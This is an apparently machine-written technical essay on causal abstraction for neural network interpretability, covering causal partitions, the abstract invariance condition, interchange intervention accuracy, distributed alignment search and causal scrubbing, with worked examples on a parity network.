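In the example, the causal partition is coarser than the observational one. The causal coarsening theorem of Chalupka and colleagues generalises this result. Among all distributions of this form that produce a given observational partition, almost all produce a causal partition that is identical to it or a coarsening of it. The exceptions form a set of Lebesgue measure zero, which has no volume in the space of possible probabilities. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extends the theorem to high-dimensional outcomes, such as recordings from a population of neurons.

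If the theorem applies, the experimenter can test one image from each observational class and merge the classes whose images have the same effect. In the example, this takes four tests, however many images there are.

The exceptions involve ties in predictive probability. Suppose the first coin adds 0.40 instead of 0.30. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar then both have a predictive probability of 0.50, so they share an observational class. But their causal probabilities are 0.30 and 0.70, so they belong to different causal classes, and testing one kind of image would give the wrong causal probability for the other.

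Chalupka and colleagues give similar counterexamples and say that they had to tune the numbers carefully to get them. Two images with different causal effects will rarely have exactly the same predictive probability by chance, but this does not imply that two images already known to be tied in this way have the same effect. For fixed probabilities of the hidden variables and images, a tie puts one equation on the numbers P(T | i, h). If there is confounding, equal causal effects put a different equation on them, and most solutions of the first equation do not satisfy the second. The theorem's claim about a given observational partition therefore seems to need a further assumption, for example that tied images share every feature that matters for the behaviour. The detailed proof fixes the causal effects first and then shows that ties between images with different effects are rare, but this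 step does not apply when the ties are fixed in advance.

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, add that such results matter only to someone who accepts Lebesgue measure as the distribution over possible distributions. A trained network is not a random draw from that space, and training may produce ties systematically. Testing several members of each observational class is safer than relying on one.

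The experiments in the 2014 paper also show how much intervention can help. Chalupka and colleagues used the theorem to assign causal labels to bar images, trained a network on them, and used the network to edit images to switch the cause on or off. Almost 40% of the first edits failed, but this fell to about 6% after twenty rounds of testing edits and retraining on the results.

### The abstract invariance condition

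The 2016 paper uses a simulated population of neurons with two responses. A horizontal bar triggers a pulse of activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar triggers a rhythm with probability 0.8. For both responses together, the causal partition has four classes of images: no bars, only a horizontal bar, only a vertical bar, and both bars. Chalupka and colleagues prove that a partition defined in this way is the coarsest one that loses no information about the effects of interventions. A researcher who cares only about the pulse can merge the four classes into two, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

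Grouping the images by whether they have a vertical bar puts images with different effects on the pulse in the same class. Inserting an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if the image also has a horizontal bar, and with probability 0 if it doesn't. Chalupka and colleagues therefore call the instruction "insert an image with a vertical bar" an ambiguous manipulation.

The abstract invariance condition rules out this kind of ambiguity. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state it for a detailed low-level model in which a function f_V computes each variable V from the variables it directly depends on, pa_V, and from background factors u_V. A map τ assigns a high-level value to each low-level value, and C_i is the set of low-level variables that make up the i-th high-level variable. The condition holds if, for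 any two low-level settings v₁ and v₂ with τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), every background u and every i,

$$\tau_{C_i}\big((f_V(\mathrm{pa}_V^{(1)},u_V):V\in C_i)\big)=\tau_{C_i}\big((f_V(\mathrm{pa}_V^{(2)},u_V):V\in C_i)\big).$$

The superscripts (1) and (2) mark the values that come from v₁ and v₂. If two settings have the same high-level description and the same background, their effects must also have the same high-level description, so two values with different high-level effects cannot share a class. The six-state automaton in the previous section violates this condition at horizon 3, because states 1 and 2 share a class but their successors do not.

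Xia and Bareinboim use total cholesterol as an example of a merged class that is not well defined. A nutritionist adds up two types, HDL and LDL, and studies the effect of the total on heart disease. HDL lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it, so two people with the same total can have different risks, and raising the total can help or harm depending on which type increases.

Whether a class satisfies the condition depends on what is downstream of it. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, describe a food scientist who replaces the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish with its calories, using 4 calories per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat. By this formula, 90 grams of carbohydrate and 40 grams of fat each count as 360 calories. Merging them is harmless when the outcome is body mass index, if that depends only on calories as the scientist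 argues, but not when the outcome is blood sugar.

### A merged class whose effect depends on its members

Xia and Bareinboim work through a case with three insurance plans and two companies, z₁ and z₂, which have equal numbers of customers. The plan alone determines the probability that a claim is approved.

| Plan | Price | Share of z₁'s customers | Share of z₂'s customers | Probability of approval |
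|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Cheap | 40% | 10% | 0.9 |
| x₂ | Cheap | 10% | 40% | 0.1 |
| x₃ | Expensive | 50% | 50% | 0.9 |

A data scientist merges x₁ and x₂ into the class "cheap" and asks how a cheap plan affects approval. Among the customers of z₁ with a cheap plan, 80% have x₁, and among those of z₂, 20% do. This gives

$$z_1:\;0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74,\qquad z_2:\;0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26.$$

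The average over all customers is 0.5. If z₁ had 70% of the customers, the average would be 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.596, even though the plans themselves would be the same. Each individual plan has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, so none of these averages is the probability for any plan.

Classes of activations can have the same problem. Suppose a researcher inserts members of a class into a model and finds that the model refuses to answer half the time. If some members nearly always cause a refusal and others almost never do, the refusal rate depends on how many of each the sample contained. Another set of prompts would give a different rate for the same model and class.

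The example also shows that the formal condition is stricter than the causal partition. For approval, the causal partition is {x₁, x₃} and {x₂}, because x₁ and x₃ both lead to approval with probability 0.9. But Xia and Bareinboim's model has a separate random factor for each plan, so the same customer might be approved under x₁ and rejected under x₃. The condition requires equal results for every background, so merging x₁ and x₃ violates it. In a language model, the rest of the prompt is part of the background. Two activations may raise the refusal rate by the same amount on average but cause refusals on different prompts.

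### Letting a class stand for a mixture

Researchers may want to keep a class that violates the condition, because a simpler description is useful even if it loses information. Xia and Bareinboim's solution, the projected abstraction, keeps the class but changes what it means to set a variable to it. Setting the plan to "cheap" now means drawing one of the cheap plans at random, with probabilities that depend on the company:

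$$P(\sigma=x_k)=P(x_k\mid X\in\{x_1,x_2\},\,z),\qquad k=1,2.$$

Here σ is the plan drawn. The construction splits σ into a recorded part, whether the plan is cheap or expensive, and an unrecorded part, which cheap plan it is. It treats the unrecorded part as background randomness, so the effect of a cheap plan is well defined. That effect is 0.74 for customers of z₁ and 0.26 for customers of z₂.

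The high-level model needs an extra dependence. In the original model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the high-level model, approval still depends on the company after the plan has been set to "cheap", because the company carries information about which cheap plan the customer has. Xia and Bareinboim tested the effect of leaving out this dependence, using images of coloured digits reduced to "light" or "dark". A neural model without the extra dependence did not learn the right answer however much data it had. When the model included the dependence, its error fell as the data grew.

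Xia and Bareinboim prove that, given a complete low-level model, their construction gives the same answers as that model to every observational, interventional and counterfactual question expressed in the high-level variables, as long as setting a merged value means drawing from the mixture. The construction recovers the average effect of the class in each context, but not the effect of a particular member. For example, a customer of z₁ with a cheap plan has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and the high-level model does not distinguish between these cases.

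In a second experiment with coloured digits, the method represented each image by a single bit and still produced convincing images in answer to causal questions. An earlier method gave decent results with 16 dimensions but failed with one bit. One bit cannot store an image, so the method samples the rest, producing a plausible member of the class that need not match the original image in its details.

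The choice of mixture is also a convention. Xia and Bareinboim consider several alternatives:

- Equal weights for all members are simple, but they make little sense if one member is much more common than another.
- Weights based on overall frequency ignore the company, so they give 0.5 for the customers of both companies.
- Using the plan each customer would have had anyway works only for customers who would have had a cheap plan, and says nothing about those who would have had x₃.

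They also reject the last option because researchers usually cannot observe what would have happened without the intervention. In a neural network, researchers can observe this by recording the activation before replacing it. The other difficulty remains because the recorded activation may belong to a different class from the one the researcher wants to insert.

### Partitions that depend on the user's goals

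The causal partition separates any two states whose effects differ, however slightly. Kinney and Watson object that this can make it too fine for practical use. In their example, a person chooses between smoking Marlboro, smoking another brand and not smoking. The probability of dying between the ages of 70 and 89 is 0.698 for Marlboro, 0.702 for other brands and 0.948 for not smoking. The causal partition puts Marlboro and other brands in separate classes because the probabilities differ by 0.004 in this age group and by 0.002 in two others.

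Kinney and Watson propose grouping actions by their value to the person making the decision. An action's expected utility is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Two actions are equivalent if both have the highest available expected utility or if neither does. This is an equivalence relation, unlike a tolerance on the probabilities. With Kinney and Watson's values for the outcomes, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, against 1,772 for Marlboro and 1,729 for other brands, so the two kinds of cigarette form one class.

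Utilities can also separate outcomes that probabilities would merge. Under each of the three choices, dying before 50 is exactly as likely as living past 90. The original method of causal feature learning, which groups outcomes as well as causes, would therefore merge the two. Kinney and Watson keep them apart because people value them very differently.

Since the grouping depends on utilities, two users may need different partitions of the same states. Suppose a researcher can insert one of three activations into a model. The first user cares only about whether the answer is correct, while the second also subtracts 0.5 if the answer is long.

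| Activation inserted | Resulting answer | Value to the first user | Value to the second user |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Correct, short | 1 | 1 |
| s₂ | Correct, long | 1 | 0.5 |
| s₃ | Wrong, short | 0 | 0 |

The first user's partition is {s₁, s₂} and {s₃}, and the second user's is {s₁} and {s₂, s₃}. Neither is finer than the other. A grouping made for one user can therefore merge states that the other needs to distinguish, even though both study the same model and agree about the effects of every state.

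The second partition also shows a weakness of the proposal. It merges a correct answer with a wrong one because neither is the best option. If s₁ becomes unavailable, the second user has to choose between values of 0.5 and 0, which the partition does not distinguish. Someone who has already decided to smoke and is choosing a brand has the same problem. A partition that separates only the best option from the rest is enough for a single decision with fixed options, but not for a safety evaluation that has to tell one bad outcome from another.

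### Checking the condition in a neural network

The abstract invariance condition is hard to verify for a language model because there are too many cases to check. Xia and Bareinboim give a different reason, that the true model is rarely available, but a researcher with a neural network's weights knows every function exactly and can compute the effect of any replacement. The condition covers every pair of members of a class and every background, and in a language model nearly every prompt produces a different activation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Even inserting each of 1,000 recorded activations into each of 1,000 prompts takes a million runs.

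A merged class is not well defined if any two of its members have different effects. Researchers can look for such pairs with swap tests, but a class that passes may still fail on members or prompts they didn't test.

Whether a merged class passes a check also depends on how the output is measured. Hardly any merged class will pass if the high-level outcome is the exact next-token distribution, but many more will if it is the top token.

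Dimension reduction, which replaces long vectors with shorter ones, can break the condition without any visible sign. Xia and Bareinboim point out that it loses information by definition, and that it violates the condition if any of the lost information matters downstream. A common method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a with a standard deviation of 10 and b with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the model answers "yes" with probability

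$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-50b}}.$$

If a and b are uncorrelated, keeping only a preserves 99.99% of the variance but merges the states (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), even though the probability of "yes" is 0.993 for the first and 0.007 for the second. Preserved variance measures how much the data vary in a direction, not how strongly the output responds to it. The Fisher information matrix measures that response, but only for small changes and only for the next token.

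A researcher who has stored only the reduced vectors cannot undo such a merger. Chalupka and colleagues assume that the recorded variables do not already merge values from different causal classes, and they leave open what happens when this assumption fails. Keeping the full activations lets a researcher check whether two states with the same reduced vector have the same effect.

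## Testing a proposed grouping by swapping activations

Researchers test a proposed grouping by swapping activations. Swaps within a class should leave the output the same, and swaps between classes should change it in a predictable way.

### The procedure on a parity network

Suppose a network receives three whole numbers a, b and c and answers "even" or "odd" for their sum. A researcher suspects that one site in the network, meaning the activation at a particular layer and position, matters only through the parity of a + b, that is, whether a + b is even or odd. This hypothesis sorts all the activations at the site into two classes. The test has five steps:

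1. State the high-level model. Here it first computes s, the parity of a + b, and then combines s with the parity of c.
2. Map its variables to places in the network. The variable s corresponds to the site.
3. Choose pairs of inputs. The network runs on the base input, and the source input supplies the replacement activation.
4. Swap. Insert the source's activation at the site during the run on the base.
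5. Compare. Make the same replacement in the high-level model, taking s from the source and c from the base, and check whether the two answers agree.

The base input (2, 2, 1) has an odd sum. If the source has a = 1 and b = 3, then a + b is even in both inputs, so the answer should stay "odd". If the source has a = 1 and b = 2, then its a + b is odd, so the answer should change to "even".

The choice of pairs matters because the result of a single swap can fit several hypotheses. In the table, each column after the first shows the answer the network would give for the base (2, 2, 1) if the site carried the information named in the column's heading. In the columns for a alone and b alone, the other number reaches the output by a different route.

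| a, b in the source | Parity of a + b | Parity of a alone | Parity of b alone | Nothing the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | odd | even | even | odd |
| 1, 2 | even | even | odd | odd |
| 2, 1 | even | odd | even | odd |

The swap with (1, 3) rules out the hypotheses about a alone and b alone, but not the hypothesis that the site has no effect. Each of the other two swaps also fails to rule out one rival hypothesis. Any two of the three swaps together rule out all the rivals.

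Even then, the site might hold the full sum a + b, or both numbers separately, with later layers working out the parity. The swaps would give the same results as if the site held only the parity. They therefore support the claim that activations with the same parity of a + b are interchangeable as far as the answer is concerned, but not the claim that the site holds no other information.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

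Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, score such tests by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps for which the network and the high-level model give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[N(b\leftarrow s)=H(b\leftarrow s)\big].$$

P is the set of base–source pairs, N(b ← s) is the network's answer to base b after the swap with source s, and H(b ← s) is the high-level model's answer after the same replacement. The indicator **1** is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. The full definition also allows swaps at several sites at once, each with its own source.

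The natural baseline for IIA is the score of a site that has no effect, which can be above zero. In the parity network with random inputs, swapping activations at such a site never changes the answer. The high-level model predicts no change half the time, so the site scores 50%.

A failed swap may also mean that the researcher looked at the wrong coordinates. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes whether two inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1. It has two hidden neurons,

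$$h_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. This happens only for the input (1, 1), so the network is always right. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second. Inserting h₁ from the source (1, 1) into a run on the base (0, 1) should then give "true", because both inputs would now count as 1. But the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by −20° recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly, and swapping the first rotated coordinate gives the predicted answer.

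In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduces, finds one by gradient descent. It keeps the network fixed and adjusts a rotation matrix to make swaps in the rotated coordinates agree with the high-level model as often as possible. Each swap rotates the activation, replaces some of its coordinates with those of the source activation under the same rotation, and rotates the result back.

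Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are either both matching or both mismatched. The high-level model checks each pair separately and then compares the results. DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. Aligning the variables with individual neurons instead gave 60% with a brute-force search and 73% with the alignment closest to the rotation that DAS had found.

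The DAS figure should be read with caution because it is the best of three runs, measured on the same data that trained the rotation. The search itself can also produce good scores. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained random networks that were no better than chance at the task, IIA rose as the hidden layer became much larger than the input. A researcher who searches for an alignment should therefore score it on new pairs and run the same search on a random network of equal size.

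### What an average can hide

Suppose 188 of 200 swaps in the parity network give the predicted answer, for an IIA of 94%. If all 12 failures occur among the 15 swaps in which a is negative, accuracy is 3/15 = 20% for those swaps and 100% for the other 185. The overall IIA hides the fact that the grouping fails when a is negative. Fifteen swaps is a small sample, but the exact 95% confidence interval for accuracy on them, about 4% to 48%, is still far below the overall 94%.

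The two-neuron network has the same problem. Without the rotation, swapping h₁ across all 16 base–source pairs gives an IIA of 15/16, again about 94%. But only two of the 16 swaps should turn a "false" into a "true", and one of those two fails.

The mix of pairs also affects the average. Here are invented results for a site that has no effect on the parity network's answer:

| Parity of a + b in the base | Parity of a + b in the source | Swaps | Correct |
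|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 90 | 90 |
| Odd | Odd | 90 | 90 |
| Even | Odd | 10 | 0 |
| Odd | Even | 10 | 0 |

The IIA is 90% because most swaps stay within a class, where the swap should leave the output unchanged. Researchers should report the accuracy for each combination of classes separately, along with the lowest of these accuracies and the pairs that failed. If they find a subgroup with low accuracy by searching the failures, they should confirm it on new pairs, since a long enough search will find some such subgroup.

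A perfect score on a small subgroup is weak evidence. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) reports an upper 95% confidence bound on each failure rate instead of the observed rate. If n independent swaps all succeed, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 1.5% for 200 swaps but 18% for 15. Swaps that reuse the same few inputs are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The bound also covers only randomly sampled pairs, and a deliberate search may find failures that random sampling would almost never produce.

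A swap can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the information in the activation. Inserting another activation changes the network's state by some amount, and parts of the network may be sensitive to any change of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this effect in mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. They ablated components of MambaVision, an image classifier, then repeated each ablation with the entries of the change shuffled. The shuffled change had the same size and location but no longer matched what the component had computed.

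On 50,000 images, real and shuffled ablations reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. For the smallest MambaVision model, the average difference in accuracy had a 90% confidence interval of −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points. In another image classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the control can detect information when it matters. The same control should work for swaps. The researcher shuffles the difference between the source and base activations, adds it to the base activation, and counts how often the answer changes. If the answer changes as often as it does in the real swaps, the changes in the real swaps are poor evidence for the grouping.

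### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method that Redwood Research uses to test interpretability hypotheses, makes only replacements that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right, but makes many of them in the same run. In a comparison of several testing methods on the Alignment Forum, Erik and co-authors describe an algorithm with roughly these steps:

1. Draw the network as a graph and expand it into a tree, so that every path from input to output has its own copies of the components along it. If the site feeds two later components, each receives its own copy of the site's activation, and the copies can come from different inputs.
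2. Choose a base input and compute the values of the variables in the high-level model.
3. Work back from the output. For each branch, draw a random input that gives the corresponding high-level variable the same value as before. If that variable depends on earlier ones, repeat the draw for each of them. Parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out receive activations from a random input with no restriction.
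4. Run the network on this mixture and compare the result with the original output.

For the base input (2, 2, 1) in the parity network, one copy of the site's activation could come from an input with a = 1 and b = 3, and another from an input with a = 5 and b = 1, since both sums are even. The part that handles c could come from an input with c = 7, and everything else from (3, 4, 2). The answer should still be "odd". If the researcher overlooked a direct route from a to the output, that route now carries an unrelated number, and some answers will change.

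Researchers usually apply causal scrubbing to the loss, which measures how bad a model's predictions are. They compare the average loss over all base inputs before and after scrubbing, so errors can cancel. Suppose a network is right on 180 of 200 inputs, and scrubbing turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Its accuracy is 90% before and after, even though 20 answers changed. Comparing outputs one input at a time avoids this, and Erik points out that the rest of the method doesn't depend on comparing averages. The tree is a bigger practical obstacle because it can make the running time grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

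Many studies use weaker tests. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most weights were zero, with as few as about 1 in 1,000 nonzero. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could do the task while every other component was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. Removing a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

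Gao and colleagues say that mean ablation is not a perfect measure and that full confidence in their circuits will require some variant of causal scrubbing. Mean ablation freezes components at their average activation, which can show which components a task needs but not which activations of one component are interchangeable. In the circuit that closes a quotation, for example, one component's activation is positive after a double quotation mark and negative after a single one. Causal scrubbing would swap that component's activations between prompts with the same kind of mark and check whether the model still closes the quotation correctly.

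Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of three circuits by replacing activations by hand. They also tested one description by using it to predict an error. The circuit that tracks nested lists averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should weaken the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about unusual inputs is stronger evidence than another success on the original task, though it tests only one way the description could be wrong.

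### Hypotheses that one test accepts and another rejects

Swap tests are approximations of a stricter standard. A high-level model H is a causal abstraction of a network L if, for every input x and every intervention that sets some activations I to values i,

$$\tau\big(L_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big)=H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big),$$

where τ translates from the network to the high-level model. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model. This must hold for the intermediate variables as well as the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, break such a simplification down into dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. Grouping the activations at a site is a merger of values, and the abstract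 invariance condition must hold for it to be well defined.

IIA and causal scrubbing check only the output. Locally consistent abstractions, which Erik proposed, instead check the immediate effect of each step. The researcher compares two routes: run one step of the network and translate the result, or translate first and run one step of the high-level model. This requires an explicit translation of the intermediate activations, which researchers can learn from data. Erik and co-authors conclude that any hypothesis that satisfies full causal abstraction also passes the IIA and local tests, but that probably no other test implies another. They give cases in which the verdicts differ:

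| Hypothesis | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an invented step that never affects the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Includes only one of two identical mechanisms whose results the network averages | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts | Rejects |
| Has every component store everything it receives | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

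An example for the first row is a hypothesis that adds a variable for whether a is greater than b and assigns it to a site that the parity network never uses. Swapping at that site changes neither the network's answer nor the high-level model's, so every swap agrees with the prediction. The local test fails because no translation of the site's activation gives the right value of the variable.

In the second row, both mechanisms always give the same result in an ordinary run, so the local test finds no error in a description that leaves one out. Swapping only the included mechanism reveals the omission, because the output then moves only part of the way toward the result the description predicts.

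The third row shows the finest possible grouping, in which each input is its own class. Causal scrubbing exchanges only activations in the same class, so here it has nothing to exchange and can't reject the hypothesis. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence for a coarse grouping than for a fine one. Scrubbing is stricter than the other tests only in that the tree lets it combine activations from more inputs than ordinary swaps can.

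The tests also differ in how they treat small errors. Suppose a network uses 64-bit numbers to simulate a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the hypothesis describes the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is nearly exact, so the total local error is small. But over a long simulation, the rounding errors grow until the predicted output is completely wrong, so the hypothesis fails both IIA and scrubbing.

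Swapping one site at a time can miss errors that simultaneous swaps would reveal. If a model's answer is the majority output of five copies of a mechanism, changing one copy never changes the answer, so a researcher could assign each copy a different, false role without failing a test. Early versions of interchange interventions had this weakness. Kousar and Zia's ablations show that single changes can be just as misleading in trained networks. Removing all the components of one type in MambaVision did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

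Erik argues that the stricter test, which checks effects all the way to the output, makes sense for someone who plans to edit activations, but that its advantage is less clear for predicting behaviour on new inputs. Some researchers want to flag unusual inputs by detecting when a hypothesis about normal behaviour fails. A test that forces the hypothesis to include the unusual mechanism would defeat this purpose.

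### Testing intermediate states as well as answers

Palumbo and colleagues combine checks on the output with checks on the states inside the network. They divide the network and the high-level model into matching stages and use two translations: α turns an activation into a high-level value, and γ turns a high-level value back into an activation. A hypothesis must meet four conditions, each with a failure rate of at most ε:

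- *Prefix equivalence*: after each stage, α of the network's activation equals the value that the high-level model has computed from the input.
- *Component equivalence*: the same holds for each stage alone, when the high-level stage starts from the network's translated activation.
- *Prefix replaceability*: the network gives its usual answer when the high-level model performs every stage up to a given point and γ translates the result back.
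- *Component replaceability*: the network gives its usual answer when the high-level model performs only one stage.

The prefix conditions are necessary because errors that are small at each stage can add up.

One of their experiments shows why answers alone are a poor guide. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five true-or-false variables can be satisfied, meaning that some assignment of values makes it true. The network does this with 34 neurons that respond to particular assignments. Palumbo and colleagues described these neurons in two ways, a simple one and a more complex one that uses decision trees, and obtained these upper bounds on the failure rates:

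| Check | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Keeping the answer when the high-level model replaces the stages up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple description predicts the network's internal state much less accurately but preserves its answers better, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would have chosen it.

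The results also depend on which high-level values count as the same. At an earlier stage, the high-level model represents the formula as a list of clauses. When Palumbo and colleagues treated "x or y" and "y or x" as the same clause, they found no mismatch in the test data. When they treated the two as different clauses, the bound on the failure rate rose to 84.9%. Ignoring the order within a clause was reasonable, since the rest of the network hardly responds to it.

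Palumbo and colleagues met a harder case in a network that adds numbers modulo 113. When they rounded intermediate values to one decimal place, the hypothesis failed the equivalence conditions completely. It passed without a mismatch once they grouped values by their effect on later stages. This grouping discards only differences that don't matter downstream, but they acknowledge that it also weakens the check on internal states. The test then relies more on the conditions on replaceability.

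### Hypotheses that passed tests leave open

Two hypotheses are extensionally equivalent if they have the same input-output behaviour. Palumbo and colleagues discuss an earlier example in which a network takes a positive number x and computes 1/x at some site. Under a rival hypothesis, the site carries x itself and a later step inverts it. Two inputs have the same x exactly when they have the same 1/x, so both hypotheses group the activations into the same classes and predict the same result for every swap. Neither IIA nor causal scrubbing can therefore distinguish them. This is not a problem if the goal is only to group states, but it matters if the goal is to find which step does the inversion.

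A narrow set of test inputs can hide differences that affect behaviour. Suppose a network copies the first of its two inputs to the output and ignores the second. If every test uses equal inputs, either (0, 0) or (1, 1), the hypothesis that the network copies the second input passes every swap at the site that carries the copied value. For the new input (1, 0), this hypothesis predicts 0, but the network outputs 1. Restricting the hypothesis to equal inputs makes its predictions correct again, but it is still wrong about which input causes the output.

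Tests of circuits have a similar limit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call circuits "generically non-unique", because other circuits can produce the same input-output behaviour. A circuit that reproduces a behaviour is sufficient for it under the tested conditions, but the network may not need that circuit, and another might work as well. Different algorithms can also produce the same behaviour. Adding a and b first and then c gives the same parity as adding b and c first and then a, and a network with redundant parts could contain a site that fits each order.

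The translation between activations and high-level values adds another kind of freedom. Suppose a site in the parity network simply stores a and b, and the network adds them later. A non-linear map can convert each pair into three coordinates:

$$(a,b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\text{parity of }a+b,\;\;a,\;\;\lfloor b/2\rfloor\big).$$

Here ⌊b/2⌋ is half of b, rounded down. The map loses no information, because the three coordinates determine b. For example, the base pair (2, 2) becomes (even, 2, 1). Replacing "even" with "odd" from the source pair (1, 2) gives (odd, 2, 1), which translates back to the pair (2, 3), and the network's answer flips as predicted. Every such swap succeeds, so the IIA for a parity variable at this site is 100%, even though the parity was computed by the map and the network has not yet computed it there.

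If the map is unrestricted, this trick works for many other algorithms. Different prompts almost never produce the same activation, so a flexible enough map can send each prompt's activation to the correct value of any variable the researcher chooses. For swaps, the map can assign each combination of values to an activation that produces the predicted answer, as long as the site has enough activations to choose from. Researchers can therefore learn little about the network from a perfect score with such a map.

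Even rotations leave some of this freedom. In their 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues studied a language model that decides whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, they found a part of the activation with an IIA of 100% for a variable recording whether the first word implies the second. But they could split that part further and separate out the identity of a word with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so they concluded that the model was storing the two words and not the relation between them. The same check on the network that compares pairs of objects gave about 50%, which is chance, so that network does seem to compute and store the comparison itself.

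### Narrowing the claim

The most direct way to address the problem of flexible translations is to restrict the maps. If α and γ must be linear, Palumbo and colleagues' conditions can distinguish the hypothesis that the site carries x from the hypothesis that it carries 1/x, because no linear function turns x into 1/x for more than a couple of values. With unrestricted maps, the conditions cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, and neither can the swap tests. However, a network may represent a variable non-linearly, and a linear test would then reject a correct hypothesis. Researchers should choose the family of maps before testing and report it, because whether a hypothesis passes can depend on that choice.

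Testing on a wider range of inputs exposes hypotheses that pass only because of coincidences in the test data. In the copying example, one input such as (1, 0) is enough to do this. But for any finite set of test inputs, one can construct a second network that agrees with the first on all of them and differs on the next one tested, so adding inputs narrows the set of possible explanations without reducing it to one. Extra conditions such as those of Palumbo and colleagues also narrow the set, by requiring the intermediate values to match as well.

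Joshi and colleagues accept that some ambiguity will remain and ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions their claim covers, and the equivalence class of hypotheses that their evidence can't tell apart. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a new kind of intervention can separate hypotheses that had passed all the same tests.

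In a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, researchers judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This result depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some in the field use loosely.

Other researchers take a more pragmatic view. They judge an internal explanation by its success at well-chosen tasks and do not require it to be unique. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to make the swaps that were tested, since all the remaining hypotheses predict the same results for those swaps. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports conclusions about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first task but fail on the others. The disagreement therefore matters most when researchers apply a grouping to inputs or interventions they have not tested.

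A suitably limited claim about the parity network might read: "For whole numbers from 0 to 20, replacing the entire activation at this site leaves the answer unchanged if a + b has the same parity in both inputs and reverses it otherwise. This held for all 100 swaps within a class and 97 of 100 swaps between classes. All three failures involved a = 0. The swaps do not show whether the site holds the parity, the sum or the two numbers."

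## Finding groups in activations without a prior hypothesis

Researchers need a proposed grouping before they can run swap tests. Without one, they can search for groups by looking for changes to an activation that leave the output nearly the same, activations that lie close together, or parts of the network that play a similar role in a computation.

An invented example shows how much the results can differ. A model answers multiple-choice questions with "A" or "B". Its activation has two coordinates, t and b. The value of t depends on the topic, and the model answers "A" if b is positive and "B" if b is negative.

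| State | Topic | t | b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Geography | 0 | 0.1 | A |
| s₂ | Geography | 0 | −0.1 | B |
| s₃ | History | 10 | 0.1 | A |
| s₄ | History | 10 | −0.1 | B |

States s₁ and s₂ are 0.2 apart but produce different answers, while s₁ and s₃ are 10 apart and produce the same one. Grouping by distance gives {s₁, s₂} and {s₃, s₄}, whereas grouping by effect on the answer gives {s₁, s₃} and {s₂, s₄}. Grouping by role sorts parts of the network instead of states, so the neurons that set t would form one group and those that set b another.

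### Regions where the output barely changes

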